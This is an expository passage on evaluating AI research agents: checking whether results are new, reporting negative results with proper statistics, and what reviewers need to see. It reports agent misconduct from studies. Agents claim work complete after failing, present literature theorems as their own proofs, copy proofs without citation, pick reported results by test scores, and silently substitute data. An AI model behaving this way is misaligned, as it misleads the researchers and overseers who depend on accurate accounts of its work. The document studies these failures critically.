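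Repeating a review doesn't necessarily catch errors that it missed the first time. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify then found one and suggested repairs. With even an independent 25% chance of catching the error in each round, all twelve would have missed it only 3% of the time, so the reviewers probably shared a blind spot. An operator would do better to change the method of review than to repeat it.

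An error in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after the preprints were revised.

### What AI has proved

AI has now settled some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Besides the unit-distance and Jacobian results, OpenAI's models proved in August 2026 that non-sofic groups exist and disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, both with Lean proofs. On November 20 Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read them all, because Lean's kernel can check the steps and a person can check the short statement of the theorem.

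The statement being proved isn't always so clear. In September OpenAI released a Lean proof, about 230,000 lines long, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof does not cover the equations without an outside force, and mathematicians disputed whether its formal statement captured the informal one.

Famous successes are weak evidence of how likely an agent is to solve the next problem, because announcements usually leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the others solved none. The benchmark may understate what the models can do, since an agent can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

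## Finding out whether a result is already known

In January 2026 two AI systems produced a counterexample for Erdős problem 397, with a proof in Lean. Lean's check confirmed that the proof was correct, but it could not show whether the result was already known. Bloom's website listed the problem as open, but Liu notes that it had already appeared as Problem 3 on Day 1 of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

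### Five ways a result can be old

- Somebody has published the same result. Problem 1043, about polynomials, was still marked open in 2025, although a 1961 paper had answered it in a brief comment between two theorems.
- The result follows directly from published work. Part of problem 750 asks for a certain kind of graph in which any *m* points include nearly *m*/2 with no links between them. A 1982 paper had built graphs in which nearly all of the *m* points split into two groups without internal links, so the larger group is the answer.
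- The method has another name. The agent in the running example shows its classifier difficult images more often. Computer vision researchers call this hard example mining, and boosting, a technique from the 1990s, rests on a similar idea.
- The agent looked up the answer during the task.
- The model absorbed the answer in training and reproduced it without credit.

The examples from problems 1043 and 750 come from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which also describes a case where GPT-5 recalled a proof without crediting its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it gave an elegant proof that the answer is at least *n*/2, rounded down. The two then completed the answer by finding a construction that matched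 this bound exactly. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof that GPT-5 gave.

When an agent recalls a published result without crediting it, the recall is hard to detect because the agent's log may contain no trace of the source. But GPT-5 Pro, which had first been asked to solve the problem, named Alon's paper and the theorem when somebody later asked it in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question. Operators should always ask an agent what is already known about a problem as well as asking it to solve the problem.

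### A search procedure

A quick search before the project starts can save all the work of rediscovering a known result. The full search belongs at the end, when the claim is in its final form.

1. Write the claim without the project's own names. For the running example, this might be "training more often on examples the model gets wrong improves accuracy".
2. Restate it in the vocabulary of neighboring fields. Besides hard example mining and boosting, the search should cover importance sampling (from optimization) and prioritized replay (from reinforcement learning).
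3. Search separately for the statement, the method and the consequences. The answer to Erdős problem 515 was in a paper that proved something more general, in different terms, and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question.
4. Follow citations both ways from the closest papers. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, too many for most people to read but not for an agent.
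5. Look through problem lists, forum threads, competition problems, theses and papers in other languages. Most of the work behind the answer to problem 1043 was in German.
6. Give the bare claim to a second agent in a fresh session. Tell it that the result has probably been published and that its job is to find out where.
7. Send the claim and the closest papers to a specialist.

Someone has to open every reference the agents return, because an agent told to find prior work may present a loosely related paper as prior work. Bubeck and colleagues saw no invented references in their searches, but GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

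The operator should save each query, its date, the index searched, and the closest works found, with a note on how each work differs from the claim. The operator can then write, for example, "No prior result found as of December 5, 2026; the closest work proves the case of fixed *k*." The operator should never write that the search proved the result new.

### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

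In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

The searches themselves were good work. A month later, Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, described them under the heading "Deep literature search". For each problem, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label. It found solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. The original post would have been accurate if it had said "found published solutions".

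These searches led Bloom, Tao and others to post their failed searches on the website too. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the literature. It helps the next person as long as it includes the model and the date, since a newer model may find what an older one missed.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Aletheia's run on 700 Erdős problems, all marked open at the time. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

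| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Intended question: Aletheia pointed to a published solution | 5 |
| Intended question: Aletheia gave its own argument, and people later found an earlier solution | 3 |
| Intended question: seemingly new answer to part of the problem | 3 |
| Intended question: seemingly new answer to the whole problem | 2 |

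Aletheia addressed 13 of the problems as intended, but eight of those already had solutions. It misread 50 others, often in a way that made the problem trivial. Most of these misreadings came from technical terms with several valid meanings, because nobody had given the agent the website's definitions.

Feng and colleagues spent longer checking the literature than on any other step. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but they and outside experts then found earlier work that reduced the number to five. The researchers regard five as an upper limit. One of the five is an immediate consequence of known results, and none would make a research paper on its own.

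The researchers read Aletheia's logs for the three rediscoveries and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed those solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Human mathematicians usually duplicate each other less often than this. Feng and colleagues think this is because these solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. For instance, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered one problem, apparently without its authors noticing. There is also a selection effect, and I think a strong one. An agent going through a long list solves the easy problems first, and an easy problem that has supposedly been open for decades may well have been solved and forgotten.

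Between Aletheia's run in early December 2025 and the paper's release in late January, other people independently reached five of the 13 results. An operator should therefore repeat the search for existing results just before release.

### What a failed search is worth

Four of Aletheia's nine apparent novelties did not survive the search. Suppose that 40% of the results an agent believes to be new are in fact known, and that a search finds prior work 80% of the time when it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the result is known is still

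0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 12%.

A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce this to 3%. But two searches of the same indexes are not independent. If a tenth of the known results are missing from every index the agents can reach, then no number of searches can bring the chance below

0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 6%.

A specialist is worth asking mainly because they may remember a lecture, a thesis or a remark in an old paper that no index covers.

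The 80% is an assumption. Operators can measure the figure for their own setup by restating 20 published results in unfamiliar terms and counting how many the searching agent traces to their sources.

### Problem 728

Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. The problem is to determine how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how the solution came to be called new.

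On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. The question on the website was vague, and participants in its forum decided that the proof settled only one version of it. Two days later the same systems proved the version the participants had agreed on. A forum member called KoishiChan then searched for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had found prior work for several other AI results, so this was some evidence that the proof was new. In a write-up dated January 27, Sothanaphan reported that no prior literature had been found "as of the date of this writing".

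The write-up also discusses the closest earlier work, which is easy to miss from the problem's original wording. If *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, the condition becomes that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*. This resembles a problem in a 2015 article by Carl Pomerance on the divisors of C(2*m*, *m*). Pomerance showed that, for any fixed *k* of at least 1, *m* + *k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost all *m*. The AI proof uses the same main tool but lets *k* grow with the logarithm of *m*.

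Forum participants asked Pomerance, who replied on January 11 that a change to his argument should give a similar result, and then wrote it up. In the paper by Feng and colleagues, Barreto also stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human ones. So nobody has found a published solution, but an expert could have produced one fairly quickly from published work. A report that mentions only the lack of a published solution would overstate the achievement.

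### How often earlier work turns up

Tao's community wiki tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries as of June 30, 2026. For 57 problems, the wiki lists a standalone AI result with no comparable literature identified. For another 24, someone later found comparable literature. If the two groups don't overlap, earlier work has been found for 24 of 81 problems, or 30%, and the share can rise as people keep looking.

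These counts are a poor measure of how often AI succeeds. Contributors choose what to list, nobody records how many problems the systems attempted, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. A problem can also appear in more than one category.

Outside the Erdős list, too, many questions posed as open already have answers. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) searched functional analysis papers for phrases such as "we ask" and "we do not know", and had agents attempt the questions they found. From a queue of 1,433 papers, the agents recorded 126 claimed solutions and 102 claimed counterexamples. They also recorded 140 questions that another paper had explicitly answered, and 116 that could be answered with a known theorem after the agent reformulated them. More than half of the apparently settled questions (256 of 484) therefore needed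 no new mathematics.

Besides the 256 old answers, there were 228 claims of new ones, which are less certain because they were still awaiting human review. Human reviewers had rejected ten of the 41 results they had reviewed. Acuaviva and Acuaviva also warn that their literature searches were not exhaustive. Some agents found a theorem in the literature and at first wrote as if they had proved it, so the researchers put answers from the literature in their own categories. Other agents attempted a question that was answered a few pages later in the paper that posed it.

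### Problems with no published answer

Evaluators can test whether an agent can prove a result, rather than find it, by using problems whose answers are not online. First Proof used lemmas from unpublished research. Mathematicians already had solutions but withheld them until the systems had answered.

This prevents an agent from looking up the answer, but not from borrowing a method. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) summarizes what the judges found in the second round of First Proof. The systems did better on problems that resembled published results, and in several cases they adapted an existing proof line by line, keeping its notation and terminology without citing it. A human reviewer would have called this plagiarism. The third round scored attribution separately from correctness and exposition, so the scores now show a missing citation even when the proof is correct.

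In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured how much agents gain from looking up answers. They collected problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026 and tested seven agents on 40 of them under three conditions: without internet access, with a search limited to pages from before the solutions appeared, and with the live web. The best agent, GPT-6.1-sol, solved 7 problems without internet access and 27 with the live web. The restricted search gave no consistent benefit.

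Across all agents, 167 of the 181 successes with live web access came after the agent had opened a page with a known solution. No agent solved Erdős problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts with it succeeded. In each of those 11, the agent had first opened the problem's page or its forum thread, which linked to a Lean proof.

The agent may have recalled even some of the seven offline solutions from training, because for 25 of the 40 problems, an OpenAI model had produced the key mathematics or a solution had appeared by GPT-6.1-sol's training cutoff. The agent solved four of the other 15. Operators can check their own results the same way by logging every page the agent opens and repeating the task offline if any page contains the answer. If the agent succeeds offline, it didn't look up the answer during that attempt, but it may still have recalled it from training.

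### The A-Lab dispute

In chemistry, researchers also need to know what an experiment produced before they can claim it is new. In November 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They presented these as new materials. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reexamined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

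Their main objection was that the computer predictions placed each element at fixed positions in the crystal, while many known compounds are disordered, meaning that two elements share the same positions at random. The critics estimated that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the automated analysis was not good enough to tell them apart. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended its main claim that an autonomous laboratory could make the targets, but accepted that a person could analyze the samples better.

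A database search would not have prevented this, because the predicted ordered compound may be absent from the database. The searcher also has to look for known materials with the same elements in similar proportions and test whether the sample is one of them.

### Automated novelty checks

Porto built a program, AViD Journal, that tries to decide whether the theorems in a paper are new. A language model translates each theorem into Lean, and the program then asks up to three questions:

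1. Can one of six automatic Lean commands prove the theorem? If so, it is trivial.
2. Does the theorem already exist? The program searches Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two indexes with 9.2 million and 8.07 million statements. A language model judges whether the candidates from the indexes are equivalent.
3. If the theorem is in Mathlib, is the new proof different? For proofs that use the sets of lemmas *A* and *B*, the distance is 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, and anything above 0.5 counts as different.

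Two proofs that √2 is irrational share 5 of 18 lemmas, so their distance is 0.72. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes are also quite different, but their distance is only 0.5 because both Lean versions use the same ready-made lemma.

Porto tested the search on papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. The program produced faithful translations for four of these papers but did not find the earlier work for any of them. The problem was the indexes, so a better similarity measure would not have helped. Twelve withdrawn papers named the work they duplicated, most of it from before 1991, and Porto could not find any of the twelve works in either index, even by searching for its exact name.

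The program also produced false matches. It flagged a 2012 paper as a duplicate of work from 2018, and it matched three of seven papers with themselves. Porto fixed both faults by checking dates and excluding the paper under review. In another case, the search found a source that the paper had already credited for a result, but missed the proof from around 1928 that had led to the withdrawal.

Translation into Lean adds its own errors. In the first run, all five files compiled without errors because they were empty. None of the three translations of comparison papers was faithful either, so the study can't show how often the program would wrongly reject new work.

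The sample is too small for the failure rates to mean much, but the gap in coverage affects any tool that relies on the same indexes. AViD Journal labels a statement "novel" when it finds no match, though "no match in these indexes" would be more accurate. A match is worth a person's time, but finding none is very weak evidence that a result on an old or obscure topic is new.

### Rediscoveries worth reporting

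A rediscovery can be useful if the agent reports it as one. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of Bubeck's coauthors, worked on Erdős problem 490 as a graduate student before finding that somebody had already solved it in a paper with the vague title "On a problem of P. Erdős". An agent that links a listed problem to its forgotten solution can save others that effort. A rediscovery may also come with a simpler proof, or give independent support to a result that few people have checked.

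Rediscovery can also be a fair test of an agent's ability. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper about gradient descent, a standard method for minimizing a function. The paper proved that a certain property holds for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* limits how quickly the function's slope can change. A later version, which the model did not receive, raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, the best possible value. GPT-5 Pro proved the property up to 1.5/*L*, two thirds of the way from the first limit to the best possible one.

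Bubeck chose a paper too recent to be in the training data, checked that the model had not searched the web, and noted that the model's proof differed from the published one. He also said this was the first paper he tried, so the success was not picked from many attempts.

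## Reporting negative and inconclusive results

An experiment that finds no effect can be weak evidence that the effect is absent, just as a literature search that finds no earlier work is weak evidence that a result is new. Suppose the agent in the running example tries adding blurred copies of the training images. It trains the classifier on five seeds with the copies and five without, averages 71.3 percent with them and 71.0 percent without, and reports that blurring has no effect. Four different situations could have led to that report.

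| Situation | Example | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is absent or small | Enough seeds to rule out a gain of half a point | Blurring doesn't help by an amount that matters |
| The test was too weak | Five seeds per method | Very little, since a gain of 1 point is still possible |
| The implementation failed | A bug leaves the copies sharp | Nothing about blurring |
| The agent stopped early | It tried one blur strength out of six | Nothing about the other five |

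The distinction between negative and inconclusive results also matters to the agent's own search. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out that if a robotic laboratory records a failed transfer or a bad measurement as a low score, its optimizer will draw a false conclusion about the material. The laboratory also loses real findings if it attributes every disappointing result to a hardware fault.

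The closing message rarely shows which situation the agent was in. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of Claude Code with ten different models, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

### What five seeds can rule out

With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of

0.8 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.51.

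The 95% confidence interval is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −0.7 to 1.3. If an agent computed such intervals in many experiments, about 95% of them would contain the true effect. This one contains both zero and a gain of 1 point.

The smallest gain that this test would detect with 80% power is

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.51 = 1.4 points,

or about 1.6 if the agent has to estimate the standard deviation from the same ten runs. It would miss a true gain of 1 point about half the time and a gain of 0.6 points 78% of the time.

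Researchers often conclude that there is no effect because a test was nonsignificant. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a nonsignificant test.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. Somebody first has to decide what counts as too small. In studies of back pain, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a threshold of 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale, because patients begin to feel slightly better at that point.

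Suppose the operator decides that a change of less than 0.5 points in either direction doesn't matter. The agent then runs two one-sided tests, one against a true gain of 0.5 or more and one against a true loss of 0.5 or more. If it rejects both possibilities at the 0.05 level, it may conclude that any effect is smaller than 0.5. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate at its own end.

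| Seeds per method | Measured gain | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.69 to 1.29 | −0.53 to 1.13 | Inconclusive |
| 44 | 0.1 | −0.23 to 0.43 | −0.18 to 0.38 | Any gain is too small to matter |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.33 | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| 44 | 1.2 | 0.87 to 1.53 | 0.92 to 1.48 | A gain that matters |

With five seeds, the 90% interval extends 0.83 points either side of the measured gain, so the agent could not have shown equivalence even if the two averages had been identical. Lakens gives a formula for the number of seeds per method. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±Δ takes

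*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (*σ*/Δ)²,

which is 44 for *σ* = 0.8 and Δ = 0.5. The 29 seeds in the earlier frozen plan would give only a 54% chance. If the operator cares only about gains, the agent can drop the test for a loss and needs 32 seeds.

The operator should fix Δ before the runs, since an agent that has seen the interval can pick a value just outside it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, also want researchers to state the bounds prominently and justify them. Where nothing else suggests a value, Lakens proposes the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test for. That is honest but may not be useful, because five seeds would give a Δ of about 1.5 points and few readers would have asked whether blurring adds that much.

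These intervals are also a reason to be more cautious about the earlier test that swapped difficulty ratings between images. The test didn't support the agent's explanation, but it didn't refute it either, because the interval included a contribution from image difficulty of up to 0.5 of the 0.6 points. Ruling out a contribution of 0.3 points would take about 88 seeds per version.

### When nothing happened in *n* trials

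Some negative results are counts of zero failures. Suppose an agent trains a classifier 60 times, training never breaks down, and the paper calls the method stable. If each run independently breaks down with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no breakdown in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it also applies to a random search for counterexamples. For 60 runs the bound is 5%, so the method could still break down as often as once in 20 runs. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. For five trials it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

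*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends using the rule and also checking how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for the events. If the agent's monitoring detects only half of the breakdowns, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

A paper that reports only "0%" leaves out the number of trials, which readers need to interpret the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that, without a denominator or a rounding rule, "0%" may not mean zero events, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%. A test can also be too small to detect rare events. If a model misbehaves on average once in 10,000 trials, a test with 1,000 trials will find nothing about 90% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that varying the prompts won't fix this while the rate stays that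 low.

### Positive controls

More seeds don't help if the code is broken. If a bug leaves the blurred copies sharp, the agent is comparing two nearly identical methods. The difference will be close to zero and, with 44 seeds, will probably pass the equivalence test, which makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

The agent should run a positive control, a test on something known to work. It could run the same code with mirror-image copies instead of blurred ones, a standard technique that usually improves image classifiers. If accuracy doesn't rise, the agent should suspect its setup before it attributes the negative result to blurring. It should also look at some of the blurred images, because the control doesn't test the blurring code.

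In *RECLAIM*, the benchmark on reproducing machine-learning papers, the most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful runs that had to rebuild something usually checked the new part against a published value before using computing time on it. Agents also failed to recognize success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 27.

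*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an agent that concluded its method "doesn't scale" after its program ran out of memory. The program had been storing a large matrix unnecessarily, and once the agent removed it, the method clearly beat the baseline. The paper's instructions now tell agents to treat a crash as a bug and to use small trial runs only for finding bugs, never for drawing conclusions.

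Code can also run without errors but test the wrong idea. In *AIM* (2026), an auditing agent compares each program with the idea it is supposed to implement. If they differ, the system rewrites the description of the idea to match the program and records the score under the new description, so a failure doesn't count against an idea that wasn't tested.

Operators can also measure how often an agent misses real effects. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives agents research questions that published papers have already answered, then looks for the cause of each miss. If an agent misses half of the known effects in such a test, its reports of "no effect" on new questions deserve little trust.

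### Two shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues saw most of these problems in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months working on the question.

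Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can separate and control its personality traits. The other was about building a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, is losing accuracy on new data whose correct answers are not yet available. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 in API credits for the language model, separate GPU credits, and web access.

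The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. The personality agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector could gain anything from the model's internal signals.

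Viet Nguyen, an author of the original TabPFN paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy that is highly non-scientific". Nguyen also knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the individual null results may well be correct. But six failed signals don't support a conclusion about all possible signals.

Synthetic data can make a method look better than it is, as well as worse. The detector the agent recommended scored 0.76 on synthetic changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

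The personality paper lacked a working positive control. The agent was testing whether the personality traits it studied affected harmful behavior, but it never got the model to behave harmfully. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, largely blamed the small training sets.

### Caveats instead of experiments

The agents received plenty of criticism. A helper agent that saw only the paper and a review form graded successive drafts and never recommended acceptance. In its final review of the TabPFN paper, it raised nearly the same objection as Nguyen: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

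The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In its final review of the personality paper, the helper mentioned "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers", and Africa found the text so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. After one harsh review, though, the personality agent ran stronger experiments, and a fair comparison with a rival method overturned the agent's main claim. But neither agent started again with a new approach. Lack of money wasn't the reason, since R&D World reports that they used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000.

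The reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Only one agent used its paid credit for the strongest outside review tool. An operator could ask the reviewer for the one fatal objection to the paper and the experiment that would answer it, and hold back the minor comments until the agent has run that experiment. The reviewer rejected every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so it is unclear whether it would have recognized a good one.

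Other researchers have seen similar behavior. *Agon* (2026) describes an agent that accepted every criticism without checking it, until its idea had shrunk to a safe and uninteresting proposal. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of model and software. They concluded that current agents don't check their output against their findings and revise it when the findings don't support it, though they are less confident in their labels for this kind of failure than for the others.

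To check whether the problem was specific to one model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by using a dataset with real changes outside its control. But it spent most of its $3,000 trying out hypotheses before scaling one up, ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left, and again produced underpowered experiments and a negative finding.

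The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have led them to present a failure as a finding. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the findings tentative and plan tests with newer models, so the low scores may soon be out of date. Six failed signals don't justify the word "impossible" in any paper, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

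### A template for negative reports

Zimmer and colleagues require a written entry for every experiment, including failures, with its goal, hypothesis, method, results and analysis. A negative report also needs a positive control and the effect size the test ruled out. Here is a negative report for the blurring experiment, supposing the agent ran it properly.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do blurred copies of the training images raise test accuracy? |
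| What the agent tried | One blur strength out of six planned, with 44 seeds per method; link to the attempt record |
| Evidence that the implementation works | Sample images are blurred; mirror-image copies, run through the same code, raised accuracy by 1.5 points (90% interval 1.2 to 1.8) |
| Smallest gain that matters | 0.5 points, fixed before the runs |
| Effect size excluded | Gains of 0.5 points or more (measured gain 0.1, 90% interval −0.2 to 0.4) |
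| What remains untested | Five blur strengths, other datasets, larger models |
| Why the work stopped | The agent had used its budget of 132 runs |
| Conclusion | At this strength and on this dataset, blurring does not raise accuracy by 0.5 points or more |

If a method is meant to correct something, the report should also state how much there was to correct.

If the test was too weak, the agent should conclude that the experiment didn't settle the question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a reviewer objected to one agent's claim about embeddings, and the agent then found a good wording: "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

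### Failed proof attempts

"The agent could not prove it" is a much weaker statement than "this method cannot prove it", which itself needs an argument, or "it is false", which needs a counterexample or a disproof. A report on a failed attempt should contain:

- the exact statement, in Lean if the agent used it, and any weaker versions it tried;
- each approach and the step at which it broke down;
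- the range of any search for counterexamples;
- a positive control, such as a known theorem of similar difficulty that the same setup did prove;
- the time and money spent, and the approaches that remain untried.

The most useful part is often what the agent managed to prove on the way. Take the earlier claim that if three classifiers are each right more than half the time, so is their majority vote. A proof attempt might begin by counting correct answers. An image on which the vote is right has at most three, and any other image has at most one. So if each classifier has accuracy *a* and the vote has accuracy *V*,

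3*a* ≤ 3*V* + (1 − *V*), which gives *V* ≥ (3*a* − 1)/2.

For *a* just above 1/2, this guarantees only a little over 25%, and the proof fails. But if *a* is above 2/3, *V* is above 1/2. A report that ends with "proof failed" would omit this theorem. The agent can also use the inequality to narrow its search for a counterexample to images with exactly three correct answers or exactly one. The five-image counterexample in the earlier section has this form.

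### Successes need a denominator

Readers need to know about failures to interpret successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. Kirgis and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust accepted papers as evidence of an agent's ability. When Sakana AI tested AI Scientist-v2, one of three submitted manuscripts scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. Knowing that three were submitted lets readers see how little this result establishes, since the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

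The same reasoning favors publishing null results. If only successes are published, the literature overstates how well methods work, and other researchers repeat the failures. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) makes this argument. Hugging Face offered an award for the best falsification or negative result in its ICML challenge.

Agents can produce weak null results faster than anyone can read them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a method adds 0.6 points. A null result from five seeds per method should lower this only to 45%, while one from 29 seeds should lower it to 17%. A hundred papers of the first kind would take a long time to read and provide very little information. They could also lead people to abandon a good idea if they take "no effect" at face value. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and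 Critiques” Track* (2025) argues that flawed papers already waste the time of researchers who build on them. A false negative can also waste researchers' time by sending them to other methods.

Weak results are worth keeping because they can be pooled. Ten independent five-seed comparisons of the same two methods amount to 50 seeds per method, enough to test for a difference of 0.5 points. This works only if nobody has left out the unfavorable comparisons. A null result merits a full paper if it rules out an effect people care about or contradicts a published claim. The rest belong in a searchable database, each as a completed template with the score for every seed.

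## Reviewing the work and stating what has been checked

A reviewer of an agent's null result or theorem can check only what the operator supplies, which is often just the paper.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. They first looked for four faults in two open-source research agents from 2025, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, which used language models that are now well out of date. To keep the agents from recalling answers from training, the researchers invented a task of sorting strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule.

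- **Convenient benchmarks.** Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets had random names, but the instructions listed a best known score for each, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four on the list in 82% of runs. AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when the researchers hid the scores.
- **Data leakage.** The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data. But Agent Laboratory in 2 of 20 runs, and AI Scientist-v2 in 5 of 20, used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and some of the papers didn't mention it. This explains the impossible accuracies described in the first section.
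- **Metric misuse.** The systems could report either of two equally valid measures, and the researchers corrupted the labels so that one came out lower. Neither system consistently picked the flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first.
- **Post-hoc selection.** The researchers took five candidate results from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. AI Scientist-v2 then chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time. Before the swap, it had never done so. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using test scores to decide what to report.

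For each fault, Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The systems rarely or never committed some faults, such as leakage, so the researchers planted these by editing the code and logs. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
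|---|---|---|---|---|
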